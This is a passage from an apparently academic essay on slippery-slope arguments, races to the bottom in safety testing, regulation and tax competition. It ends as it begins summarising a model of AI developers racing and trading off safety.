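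His reply depends on rejecting, as most theories of vagueness do, the premise that one small step never makes the difference. He admits that he hasn't solved the version with imperceptible steps, because it is hard to see why anyone should turn down $10,000 to avoid something she can't feel. Voorhoeve and Binmore reduce that problem with their argument about the meter, which shows that the steps can't all leave her feeling the same.

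Elson's advice to someone choosing a setting is close to Tenenbaum and Raffman's. All three allow stopping anywhere in a middle range and advise against going to the end. But Elson thinks each step beyond that range is a mistake, while Tenenbaum and Raffman think the mistake may lie only in taking too many.

### "Why not one more?"

When Alice reaches her planned stopping point of 25, a friend may ask why she doesn't turn the dial once more. That's a fair question about a single step, and she may have to admit that one more would do her no real harm. But it's a much weaker objection to her plan, because the friend could ask the same question at 26 and at every later setting. To object to the plan, the friend has to name another stopping point, such as 40, and explain why it would be better, so that Alice can compare the two.

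The figures in the last table also help with the dispute between Bratman and his critics. Suppose Alice planned to stop at 9 and is now tempted by 10. If she is certain to stop at 10, she gains 0.7 units by going on, and Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that she does nothing irrational. But if breaking the plan might lead her to keep going until 15, where she would be about 29 units worse off than at 9, then a chance of just over 2% that this happens is enough to make the extra step not worth taking. Near a flat peak, one more step gains her little, so even a small doubt about whether she will stop afterwards is a good reason to keep to the plan.

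Sometimes Alice should abandon her planned stopping point. A number chosen in advance can still be a bad one, and if she had planned to stop at 900, she would do well to stop sooner. She may also learn something new, such as that a drug halves the pain at every setting, which changes the comparison. But she knew when she made the plan that 26 would feel like 25, so that isn't a reason to abandon it.

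A reason that won't recur can also justify an exception. If someone offers Alice a million dollars for a single extra turn and will never repeat the offer, she can accept it without giving herself the same reason to turn the dial again. Similarly, a firm might release a batch one week early because a hospital has run out, then run the full test on the next batch. The wish for another 10,000 dollars is different, because it will be just as strong the following week.

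If the drug does arrive, Alice should choose a new stopping point before she turns the dial past 25. To choose it, she should again compare settings that are far apart, this time taking the drug into account.

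## Testing a slippery-slope argument

Alice turns her own dial, so nobody else can move it to 26 if she stops at 25. A manager who agrees to cut one week from a safety test has less control, because a new chief executive or next year's board may decide on the next cut, and they may not share her view of where to stop. So she might oppose a cut she thinks is harmless on the ground that it could help others make a harmful one. This is a *slippery-slope argument*: an argument against a first step on the ground that it makes a worse later step more likely or harder to refuse. We'll call the first step A, the later step B and the present position 0.

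*Slippery Slope June*, a blog post by the law professor Eugene Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, disagrees both with people who think the words "slippery slope" settle a question and with people who reject every such argument as a fallacy. One decision can lead to another in several ways, but people can also resist the slide.

### Different arguments under one name

Sometimes the speaker means that the reason for A supports B equally well, so anyone who accepts A for that reason is already committed to B. Stating the reason in full helps test this claim. If a firm cuts the twelfth week of its test because a rival tests for less time, it may have the same reason to cut the eleventh. But if it cuts the twelfth week because the checks in that week repeat earlier ones, it has no reason to keep cutting once the repeats are gone.

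*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) gives a legal example. Suppose a court allows a ban on racist insults because insults add little to political debate. The same reason might justify bans on profanity and flag burning. But supporters of the ban could argue that only bigoted insults have so little value, and then the other bans wouldn't follow. Volokh thinks defenders of a first step can always find a narrower reason like this, so objecting that their original reason would also justify later steps is seldom enough by itself.

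Other speakers object that any line between A and B would be arbitrary. *Which slopes are slippery?* (Williams, 1995) calls this the "arbitrary result" argument and contrasts it with the "horrible result" argument, which objects to what lies at the bottom of the slope. The arbitrary-result argument has the same weakness as the sorites paradox, because one week of testing can be too short even if nobody can say exactly where "too short" begins.

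The causal version is usually the one to worry about. It is a prediction that if we do A, other people will be more likely to do B. Williams gives the example of in vitro fertilization, which produces spare embryos. Some opponents expect that if the law allows experiments on these embryos for a limited period, there will be a "natural progression" to longer periods and eventually to experiments on developed embryos. Williams says the central question is what a natural progression means. To answer it, the opponents would have to say who would extend the limit and why.

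Someone who makes a slippery-slope argument may already agree with the common reply that we can easily tell A from B. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Rizzo and Whitman, quotes a 1985 definition by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Under that definition, the speaker concedes that A looks harmless and differs from B, the "danger case", but claims that allowing A makes B more likely.

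People may not hold a line even if it is reasonable to draw. Volokh says we should ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there, rather than whether we can. *Living on a Slippery Slope* warns that people may slide for psychological or political reasons even when there is a good answer to the logical argument. But an arbitrary line may hold for decades because nobody finds it worth moving.

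Another reply is that we can accept A now and refuse B later if B is bad. Rizzo and Whitman answer that accepting A may change the costs and benefits of B by then, and that "we" are many people, none of whom controls the whole series of decisions. A single person may also want to refuse A in case they are too weak to refuse B later. Schauer, whom Volokh quotes on this point, compares this to keeping no cigarettes in the house while trying to quit.

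### How A can lead to B

Volokh complains that the phrase "slippery slope" suggests a single process, when there are many. He takes his examples from American politics and offers them as illustrations rather than as evidence that the slides will happen.

Adopting A can lead to B by making B cheaper. Suppose 20% of voters oppose street cameras altogether, 20% want cameras whose recordings are soon erased (A), and 60% want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive (B). In each of the last two groups, three in ten vote no because they think cameras cost too much. A proposal to go straight to B then gets 42% of the vote and fails, but A gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and B passes with 60% even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

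Some people like the halfway position least. Economists call such preferences *multi-peaked*, because they are high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle. A voter might want marijuana to stay legal, but think that a ban everyone ignores is worse than a strictly enforced one. She will vote against a ban, and if it passes anyway, vote to enforce it strictly.

A can also change what people think is acceptable. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the government record the phone numbers a person dials without getting a warrant. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use more than 20 years later, most people on both sides assumed the Court had been right about phones. Volokh suggests that people who lack the time to study a question reasonably treat existing law as evidence about the answer. They can also forget the limits of an earlier decision. The Court had relied partly on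 callers knowing that the phone company records their numbers. That reason didn't apply to the internet, but it was no longer part of the debate.

People sometimes don't pay attention to small changes. If a legislator proposes to ban .50-caliber rifles, which few people own, most voters won't care much. Anyone who fights hard against the ban risks looking like an extremist, and reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh such proposal. A company board might argue all afternoon about a cut from 12 weeks to six, but approve six separate one-week cuts without discussion.

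The first step, A, can shift political power. Suppose half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 47.5% in favour. The legislature then requires expensive training for new buyers, and over the years the share of voters who own guns falls to 40%. The ban now has 53% support, although neither group has changed its views.

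Finally, a victory can help a movement win again just by making it look stronger, a mechanism Volokh calls political momentum. When the House of Representatives passed a gun-control measure called the Brady Bill in 1991, Congressman Charles Schumer said it had broken the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress. Legislators use recent results to guess how much a vote will hurt them at the next election. If they conclude that the gun lobby is weaker than they thought, some of them will vote for the next gun-control bill.

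### A board that votes its way down the scale

Multi-peaked preferences can produce a slide even when everyone's opinions stay fixed and everyone votes honestly. Suppose a board of nine directors can choose a safety test of 12, eight or four weeks. They fall into three equal groups:

| Group (three directors each) | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
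| Moderate | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Fast | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |

The thorough directors can explain their unusual ranking. They care most about a wear test that needs all 12 weeks. Without that test, they think testing in weeks five to eight would find too little to justify the delay, so the firm may as well release after four.

The firm now tests for 12 weeks. If someone proposes going straight to four, the thorough and moderate directors defeat the proposal by six votes to three. But if someone proposes eight weeks, the moderate and fast directors pass it by six to three. At the next meeting someone proposes four weeks, and the thorough directors join the fast ones to pass it, again by six to three. By voting for eight weeks, their first choice, the moderates helped bring about four weeks, their last choice.

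Six directors prefer 12 weeks to four, so a vote to restore the full test would pass, and the board could then repeat the same cycle of votes. But Rizzo and Whitman point out that reversing a policy is often too expensive. By the time the moderates regret their vote, the firm may have closed the laboratory that tested for wear.

The slide depends on the thorough directors' second choice. If they ranked eight weeks above four, the proposal for four weeks would fail six to three and the board would stay at eight. So a moderate deciding whether eight weeks is safe to vote for should ask the thorough directors how they would then vote on four.

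A slippery slope can end in a result that very few people wanted at the start. In an example from Rizzo and Whitman, 49% of voters want more generous welfare and nothing else. Another 49% like things as they are, but would want tighter immigration rules if welfare became more generous. Only 2% want both changes from the start. The welfare change passes with 51% of the vote, and the immigration change then passes with 51% too, although 98% of voters prefer the original position to the combination.

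If the moderates on the board foresee a further cut, they will vote against eight weeks. The firm then keeps the 12-week test, even though six of the nine directors would rather have eight. Volokh calls this the *slippery slope inefficiency*. People reject A, which most of them think is good, because some of them fear it will lead to B. In his example, voters who think gun registration is sensible may oppose it because it could lead to confiscation. A limit on B can make A easier to pass. If the constitution protected a limited right to own guns, these voters would have less to fear and might support registration.

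### Precedents and vague words

In law and public policy, people usually have to give reasons for their decisions. Rizzo and Whitman therefore describe slippery slopes as slopes of arguments, in which accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next. Officials justify a decision with a rule, and the rule with a theory, meaning a general view of what the rule is for. Anyone who predicts a slide is predicting which arguments officials will accept later, and needs to know their theories.

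Suppose judges place cases on a scale from 1, the clearest case for taking some action, to 0, the clearest case against, and treat two cases as similar if they differ by less than 0.1. They take the action in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.9 because it is similar, then at 0.85, and so on down to 0.1, where the action is clearly wrong. The direction of the slide depends on which cases come first, because judges who started from the other end would, by the same reasoning, end up refusing the action in cases that clearly called for it.

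Vague words make it easier to slide down a slippery slope. Courts won't enforce a contract that someone signed under duress, and a gun to the head is clearly duress. A threat to kill someone's pet might count too, and so might a threat to reveal embarrassing secrets. With enough cases in between, a court could end up treating ordinary hard bargaining as duress.

A more exact definition may not help if nobody can measure what it refers to. Rizzo and Whitman call this *empirical vagueness*. A firm might promise to keep the chance of a fatal fault below one in a million. If its staff can't estimate that chance, they will probably ask instead whether the new test looks much like the last one they approved.

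Disagreement about theory increases the risk, because it gives people more ways to find two cases alike. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because of its shape, but it doesn't follow that an orange is like a cigar. People who reason by analogy can make the same mistake when they don't say how the cases are alike.

Precedents can also matter because people care about their reputations. A judge who feels sorry for a poor defendant may want to make an exception to a rule, but worry about looking like a maverick. At first only the most sympathetic judges take the risk. Each exception makes the next one less conspicuous, so less sympathetic judges start making them too, and the rule may eventually become weaker than most judges want.

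### When circumstances change and principles don't

A can also change the circumstances in which people decide on B. Rizzo and Whitman consider voters who would normally oppose any law about what people eat. If the government starts paying for everyone's healthcare, these voters share the cost of other people's bad habits, and some of them may come to support limits on fatty food even though their principles haven't changed.

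Rivalry can work in the same way. Suppose two firms each test for 12 weeks. If one shortens its test, the other's policy is to test for one week less than that, but never for less than two weeks. Nothing happens until one firm cuts to 11 weeks for some unrelated reason. Its rival then goes to 10, the first firm goes to nine, and they continue until both reach two. Neither firm has changed its policy or forgotten the difference between 11 weeks and two, and everyone on both boards may think two weeks is far too short.

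Real firms don't follow such a simple policy, and where they would stop depends on their equilibrium. But the example shows why a manager's firm principles may not help much. If her cut gives the rival a reason to cut, she may soon have to choose between a worse test and a larger loss of customers.

### Evidence from history and experiments

In 1993 a member of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that there was a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission's main concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh quotes both reports, but they don't prove that opponents were right to worry. Opinion about smoking may have changed in those seven years for other reasons, in which case the ban would have come anyway. Similarly,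 confiscation followed gun registration in England, Australia and New York City, but Volokh says it's impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it.

Cases without a slide are also hard to interpret. Rizzo and Whitman note that a persuasive slippery-slope argument may prevent the slide it predicts by leading people to reject A. Counting only the slides that took place misses any that a warning stopped. And when people heed a warning and no slide follows, we can't tell whether there was ever a risk of one.

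Experiments can at least test individual mechanisms. In one that Volokh describes, people judged which of two cameras was the better deal, and half chose the mid-range model over the cheap one. When a second group could also choose an expensive model, more than two and a half times as many people chose the mid-range camera as the cheap one. Adding an extreme option had made the middle one more attractive, and researchers have found the same effect in mock juries' decisions.

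This could make a slide more likely. When a firm is choosing between tests of 12, 10 and eight weeks, eight looks extreme. Once it has settled on 10 and nobody mentions 12, the options may be 10, eight and six, and eight looks like a compromise. The people in the experiment, however, made a single choice from a fixed list. The result shows that the surrounding options can affect a choice, but not how often a first step in politics or business leads to a second. Volokh says that his analysis "cries out for empirical research" and that such research is hard to do.

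### Putting numbers on the slope

Even a real slope may not be a good enough reason to refuse A. Suppose A gains 10 million dollars and B would cost 100 million. The manager should refuse A if it raises the chance of B by more than 10 percentage points, since a 10% chance of losing 100 million cancels the gain. More generally, let p be the chance of B if she refuses A, and q the chance if she accepts it. She should refuse A when:

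(q − p) × cost of B > gain from A

The argument against A depends on how much A raises the chance of B. If B has a 40% chance of happening anyway, perhaps because a rival may soon force it, and A would raise that to 45%, A adds only 5 million to the expected cost and is still worth doing. The manager is right to worry about B, but refusing A would do little to prevent it.

Under this rule, A can also be worth refusing when B is unlikely. If B would cost a billion dollars, A is worth refusing once it adds more than one percentage point to the chance of B. Volokh similarly argues that if B would be very bad, a fairly low chance of it may be reason enough to oppose A.

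Many slippery-slope arguments involve a chain of steps, and people tend to overlook how quickly the chance of reaching the end falls with each added step. If there are seven steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

But a chain's length doesn't refute the argument. If the last step would cost 100 million and wouldn't otherwise happen, a 48% chance of it far outweighs a gain of 10 million. With a 70% chance at each step, the chance of reaching the end would be about 8%, and A would be worth doing. Any harm from the intermediate steps also belongs in the calculation.

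The steps may not be independent, either. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that her board always gives in to pressure and that it gives in only 80% of the time. The chance that it gives in on the first step is still 90%. But the chance that it gives in seven times running is about 60%, rather than the 48% it would be if the steps were independent, because each time the board gives in is further evidence that it always does.

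### A checklist for the manager

Suppose the firm is deciding whether to cut its test from 12 weeks to eight, and the manager fears that the cut will lead to a four-week test. As before, the cut to eight weeks would gain the firm 10 million dollars, and a four-week test would cost it 100 million. She can check the argument in four steps. The probabilities in these steps are invented.

1. Name the mechanism. "It's a slippery slope" isn't enough. She might say that the thorough directors will prefer four weeks to eight once the firm has given up the wear test. If she can't describe any way in which the first cut would make the second more likely, she should judge the first cut on its merits.
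2. Estimate how likely it is. She thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will propose four weeks, a 40% chance that the thorough directors would then support it, and an 80% chance that nothing would block it after that. Together these give 16%. She puts the chance of a four-week test at 4% if the board rejects eight weeks, so the cut adds 12 percentage points and she should oppose it. But this is close. If she lowered the 40% to 30%, the cut would add only eight points and she should support it. It also matters who is proposing eight weeks. Volokh thinks that voters with little time may reasonably be suspicious of a modest proposal from a group that wants to go much further, though he admits that this habit can sour public debate.
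3. Ask what could stop the slide. Perhaps the firm could promise a large customer that it will always test for at least eight weeks. If that promise lowered the 80% to 40%, the chance of a four-week test after the cut would be 8%. The cut would then add four points, and she could support it.
4. Count the slope on the other side. Volokh notes that refusing A can also lead to B, for instance if voters are so annoyed by the refusal that they turn to the people who want B. If the board rejects eight weeks, frustrated investors might replace several directors with people who want four. Suppose this raises the chance of a four-week test without the cut from 4% to 10%. Even with no promise to the customer, the cut now adds only six points, so the manager should vote for it.

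## Working out where competition will push the setting

The manager also has to think about the other firm. If she supports a cut, the rival may make a bigger one, and she would like to know whether the two firms would stop before they had no tests left. In the 12-week example, she can calculate the answer from the payoff formula, where x_i is the firm's cut in weeks and x_j is its rival's:

x_i + 2(x_i − x_j) − ¼(x_i² + x_j²)

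We first leave out the middle term, which represents customers taken from the rival. Each week cut then brings the firm 1 million in revenue. After x weeks, the harm to the firm itself grows by x/2 million per week, so the firm stops at two weeks. A single owner of both firms would stop at one, because she would also count the harm to the other firm. With two-week cuts both firms break even, although each would make 0.5 million if both cut only one week. So they cut too much even when neither can win customers by being faster.

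With the middle term restored, each week cut brings in 1 million in revenue and 2 million from customers won from the rival, so the firm keeps cutting until its own harm grows by 3 million per week, which happens at six weeks. The rival reasons the same way, so both firms cut six weeks, neither wins any customers, and each loses 12 million. This is the equilibrium because a firm that moved to five or seven weeks while the other stayed at six would lose another quarter of a million.

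A firm in this example does best to cut six weeks however much its rival cuts, even if the rival keeps the full test. If its managers say they are cutting only because the rival did, they are wrong about their own incentives.

Both firms still test for six weeks, though. A firm that cut a seventh week would take more customers from its rival, but no longer enough to outweigh the extra harm to itself. Competition therefore leads both firms to cut five more weeks than would be best for them jointly.

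### What decides where a race stops

If a firm gains s million in customers for each week by which its cut exceeds the rival's, its best cut is 2(1 + s) weeks. The example uses s = 2. Other values give very different results:

| Value of customers gained per extra week cut (millions) | Weeks each firm cuts | Payoff per firm (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
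| 2 | 6 | −12 |
| 5 | 12 | −60 |

In the top two rows, customers prefer the more thoroughly tested product, so a firm that cuts more testing than its rival loses customers. If it loses 0.5 million per week, both firms cut one week, as a single owner would. If it loses 1 million, both keep the full test, a week longer than is best for them. Competition can therefore push a standard too high as well as too low. The firms drop their tests entirely only when s reaches 5.

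The result also depends on how much of the harm a firm bears. If half the harm a firm now suffers from its own cuts fell on the public instead, each firm would cut all 12 weeks. If the law made each firm pay for all the harm its cuts cause, including the harm to its rival, each would cut three weeks. That is still more than one week, because the firms would be competing for customers.

Adding competitors can make the outcome worse even if no firm becomes greedier. Suppose the harm from each firm's cut spreads evenly across the industry, and a firm gains 2 million for each week by which its cut exceeds the others' average. The best cut for the firms as a group is still one week. But three firms would cut nine weeks each, and four would cut all 12, because each firm bears a smaller share of the harm it causes when there are more firms.

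Unlike these two firms, real firms often react to each other. If each firm's best cut is three weeks plus half of its rival's cut, one firm might cut three weeks, the other would reply with four and a half, and the first would go to five and a quarter. The increases would keep shrinking until both firms settled at six weeks. If each firm instead added three-quarters of its rival's cut, both would end up at 12. A manager who expects her cut to provoke another should therefore estimate how large the reply will be. When each reply is much smaller than the move that provoked it, the cuts soon stop growing.

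### When only one firm holds back

Suppose firm A cuts only one week, the shared best, while firm B still cuts six. A gets −18.25 million and B gets 6.75 million. Their combined result improves from −24 million to −11.5 million, but A is 6.25 million worse off than if it had also cut six weeks.

A gives up 5 million in revenue, loses 10 million in customers to B, and avoids 8.75 million in harm, which leaves it 6.25 million worse off. B gains the 10 million in customers and also avoids 8.75 million in harm, which leaves it 18.75 million better off. A's restraint therefore produces a net benefit of 12.5 million, but B receives all of it, plus 6.25 million from A.

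Holding back a little is much cheaper, and the first week of testing A restores does the most good for the least money. If A cuts five weeks instead of six, it loses only 0.25 million, because its own result changes little near its peak, and the combined result improves by 4.5 million. Going from a two-week cut to a one-week cut costs A 2.25 million and improves the combined result by only 0.5 million. A firm that can't afford to run an 11-week test alone may well be able to afford a seven-week test.

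If rivals react to each other, one firm's restraint can also lead others to hold back. In the version where each firm's best cut is three weeks plus half of its rival's, B's best cut falls from six weeks to three and a half when A reduces its own cut to one week. But if A's losses drive it out of business, its customers will end up with a firm that tests less.

The example also shows why firms may fail to agree on mutual restraint. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: trust, large gains from mutual cooperation, large losses if nobody cooperates, small losses for a company that holds back when the others don't, and small gains for a company that exploits the others' restraint. Our two firms have a lot to gain by agreeing, since each would make 0.5 million rather than lose 12 million. But if one keeps to a one-week cut, the other can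 make 6.75 million by cutting six weeks.

### "If we don't, they will"

A firm under this kind of pressure may say that its own restraint would be pointless. Glover gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003, a Polish translation of his 1975 English essay). The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same, and few of us would accept it from him. Yet anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the excuse hard to answer.

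Glover separates the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. To test the first, he imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week, the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. This time no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

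By the same principle, a firm that skips a single hour of testing is responsible for that hour's share of the harm, even if nobody can detect it. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, includes a student's objection that a person's share may still be tiny. Each driver in Los Angeles adds so little to the air pollution that it isn't clear any one of them does wrong. That seems right, but our two firms can't use this defence, because a six-week cut by one firm does 18 million dollars of harm, half of it to the other firm.

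The firm causes the same 18 million in harm whether the rival cuts six weeks or none, because the harm from the two cuts adds up. "If we don't cut, they will" is true in the example, but the rival will cut only its own test. Holding back at one week would cost the firm 6.25 million. That is a real reason to cut further, but it concerns how much the firm should sacrifice, which the firm can answer with a number.

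The excuse is stronger when the harm is already certain. Glover compares this to an election that a candidate has already won, where one more vote changes nothing. If the rival's product is sure to cause an accident that leads regulators to ban both products, the firm's own cut makes no difference to the ban, but it can still injure the firm's customers.

It also has force when one sale replaces another. If an arms dealer refuses to sell a regime 1,000 rifles and a competitor immediately supplies the same rifles at the same price, the refusal protects nobody directly. But replacement is often partial. If competitors can supply only 800, the refusal leaves the regime with 200 fewer rifles.

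Something similar can happen with testing. The example assumes that harm depends on how many weeks each firm cuts, regardless of how many products it sells, but people who leave the careful firm may buy the riskier product. Suppose firms A and B each have 1,000 customers and injure 2% of them, and a longer test would reduce A's rate to 0.5%. If nobody switched, the longer test would prevent 15 injuries. If 600 of A's customers left for B because A's release was late, total injuries would fall only from 40 to 34.

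Even when someone else would do all the same work, refusing a job can have other effects. The scientist could do more useful research that his replacement might not have done. His refusal could also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. Glover pays particular attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. One seller's contribution may be tiny, but it is part of a larger total. Nobody can predict exactly where a spiral will start or how fast it will move, so the manager can't assume that her firm's cut won't affect the rest of the industry.

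Glover doubts that the common reply to the excuse, "What if everyone did that?", helps. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons to argue that we have to describe the act fully, including the fact that someone else would otherwise do it. The question then has the same answer as asking what this one person's act would change. If we leave that fact out, we may get bad advice. For example, a country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did so might be destroyed.

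Others say they would refuse to take part even if refusing changed nothing. Glover associates this view with the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but worries that their integrity may harm others. That objection would apply to a firm that refused on this principle to shorten its test, knowing that its customers would switch to a more dangerous product. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, takes a middle position. He says every moral theory should treat making a difference as an important consideration, though not necessarily the only one.

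*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) tested in an experiment whether people use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. The excuse made people more inclined to act selfishly when no social norm classed the act as immoral, but it had no effect when such a norm existed. Most people would probably condemn a firm that sold a product with no testing at all, but few have a view about whether nine weeks of testing is too short. The excuse may therefore have the most influence over small cuts in the middle of a continuous scale.

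### Company law and pollution rules

People have argued for decades about whether governments race to the bottom too, and one of the best-known disputes is about American company law. A company can register in any state, and that state's law governs how its managers must treat shareholders. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had led a race to the bottom by writing rules that suited managers, because states earn fees from registrations and managers choose where to register. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could exploit them. The company would then struggle to raise money, so its managers had reason to choose a state with good rules.

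They disagreed about whether the people who chose bad rules would bear the cost themselves. Winter's argument is strongest for investors who can see the rules before they buy. It is weaker for people who never chose to deal with the company, such as those living next to its factory.

The legal scholar Adler (2013) makes a similar condition explicit for competition between states in general. He thinks such competition leads to better policies, even a "race toward the top", provided that states can't push the costs of their policies onto others.

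States can often send their air pollution elsewhere. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, explains that after the Clean Air Act of 1970 set national limits on pollution in the surrounding air, a state could meet them by encouraging tall chimneys, which carried the pollution away. The United States had only two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

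Revesz agrees that pollution crossing state lines calls for federal rules, but he rejects the claim that states competing for industry will generally set their own standards too low. A state offers companies the right to operate there, and we usually welcome competition between sellers. He relies on a model by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which states compete for investment that raises wages but worsens the environment. Each state does best to tax investors only enough to cover the services they use, and to tighten its pollution standard until any further tightening would reduce wages by more than the cleaner environment is worth to residents. In the model, these choices are also best for society as a whole.

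The two firms do much worse than these states because each harms the other and takes its customers. In the Oates and Schwab model, the costs and benefits of a state's standard fall on its own residents, and no state is large enough to influence the market. Revesz accepts that these conditions can fail, but says the error could then go either way. A large company may be able to bargain for a standard that is too lax, while a state with something companies badly want may impose one that is too strict. Federal minimum standards help only when a state's standard is too lax.

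His critics replied with evidence about how states behave. Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, surveyed state environmental regulators. As Revesz reports her results, nearly a third said their state had changed a standard because another state's was less strict, and slightly fewer said their state had changed one because another state's was stricter. Engel also found that many states relaxed standards to attract or keep industry, although other research showed that these standards had little effect on where companies located. She concluded that states were giving up environmental quality for almost nothing in return.

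Revesz answers that a small effect on location may still be worth having, and that Engel's survey didn't cover whether laxer standards persuaded existing companies to expand. He also points out that relaxing a standard does harm only if the standard wasn't already too strict. The survey is good evidence that states react to each other, in both directions, but it can't show that their standards ended up too low. To show that, someone would have to compare what the standards cost with what they prevented, as the owner did for her tests.

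If Engel is right that companies hardly respond to these standards, states can harm themselves by competing over them for very little gain. The two firms could do the same: if customers didn't care which product came out first, but both firms believed that each week's lead was worth 2 million, they would still cut six weeks each and lose 12 million. Before the manager cuts her test to keep up, she should check how many customers have actually left.

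A standard can also be low without a race. Swire, another of Revesz's critics, notes that around 1970 many people thought the states had failed badly on the environment and that national politics might protect it better. But a well-organized industry can win weak rules from a state government even if it has no intention of moving. To tell the two problems apart, we can ask whether the standard would still be low if no company could leave.

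Revesz also doubts that a federal standard would end a race if there were one. States that could no longer compete on pollution might offer lower taxes or relax other rules. Daniel Esty, another critic, thought this would be an improvement, because environmental harm can be irreversible and is hard to weigh against economic gains. Revesz replied that irreversible harm is a reason for caution at every level of government. Neither showed how large the shift to other rules would be. Similarly, if the two firms agreed on 11 weeks of testing, they might save money by doing less in each week.

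Sometimes competition raises standards. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) collects cases of this, including California's limits on car emissions. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cleaner cars, and then had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. In 1990 Congress brought national limits up to California's level. This works best for rules about the product itself, which apply to anyone who wants to sell it in a large market. It works less well for rules about how a factory operates, because a company can move the factory and still sell to the same customers.

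### Corporate tax rates

Tax is a better test because rates are easy to compare and have fallen a long way. The average headline rate of corporation tax in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from well over 40% in the early 1980s to a little under 25% by the mid-2020s.

In the review *Tax Competition*, the economist Devereux explains the standard theory, which goes back to a 1986 paper by George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski. Investors move their money between countries until after-tax returns are the same everywhere. If one country raises its tax on investment, it collects more for public services, but some investment leaves and its residents' incomes fall. Each government therefore sets a lower rate than it would if investment couldn't move, and provides fewer public services than its residents would like.

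The theory allows for some rates to stay above zero. Some companies earn unusually high profits from a brand or an invention, and part of a tax on those profits falls on foreign shareholders, which gives governments a reason to keep it. Companies may also accept a higher rate to stay near others in the same business. A government can charge a lower rate to companies that could easily leave, or make it easy for them to report their profits abroad, while taxing the rest in full. The headline rate is then a poorer guide to what the most mobile companies pay.

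*Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) uses data from 21 countries between 1982 and 1999 to estimate how each country's tax rates responded to the others'. It examines two kinds of competition. Governments compete for investment through the effective tax rate on a new project, which depends on allowances as well as the headline rate. They also compete for reported profits through the headline rate, because a multinational can often report its profits in a country where it does little business.

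They found both kinds. When other countries cut their headline rates by 10 percentage points, a country responded by cutting its own by about seven on average. Responses of that size make the total cuts much larger, but the cutting eventually stops. Suppose moving money abroad becomes easier, and each country would cut its rate by three points if the others did nothing. Once they all respond to each other at that strength, each ends up cutting its rate by 10 points, since 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10.

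Rates could also fall together because governments copy a fashionable idea or face the same pressures at home. Devereux and colleagues tested this using capital controls, the limits that some countries placed on moving money across their borders during this period. These controls protected countries from competition but wouldn't have stopped them copying others. They found that countries responded to each other only when both had open borders for capital, and they attributed almost all of the fall in their model's equilibrium rates to the removal of controls. Lockwood, Devereux and Redoano (2003) found some evidence that a country's tax rate fell when it lifted its own controls and when other countries lifted theirs, with larger effects in high-tax countries.

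This is fairly strong evidence that competition helped bring rates down, but it isn't conclusive. Devereux warns that whatever leads a government to open its borders may also change its views on tax. Tax systems also change slowly, so the rates in a given year may still be moving toward an equilibrium. And the estimates end in 1999, so they don't show how much of the fall since then came from competition. Governments sometimes say that they are competing, as Britain's did in 2010 when it promised the most competitive corporation tax in the G20 group of large economies. It then cut the rate from 28% to 20%.

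Falling rates don't prove that countries ended up worse off. Revenue from corporation tax has generally not fallen as a share of the economy, and Devereux suggests this may be because profits have grown. Countries might have collected more, and provided better services, if they had all kept their rates higher. Many governments evidently think so, since they have agreed on a minimum tax for large multinationals. But to show that rates fell too far, they would also need to know how much higher rates would have reduced investment and wages.

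## What models and experiments say about AI races

Economists could study tax competition with decades of data from 21 countries. No comparable data exist for AI races, so researchers rely on models and on experiments in which people or language models play a simplified race. These can show what would happen if developers had certain incentives, but not whether real developers have them.

### Choosing safety once

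The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2013 and published in 2016. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

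A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

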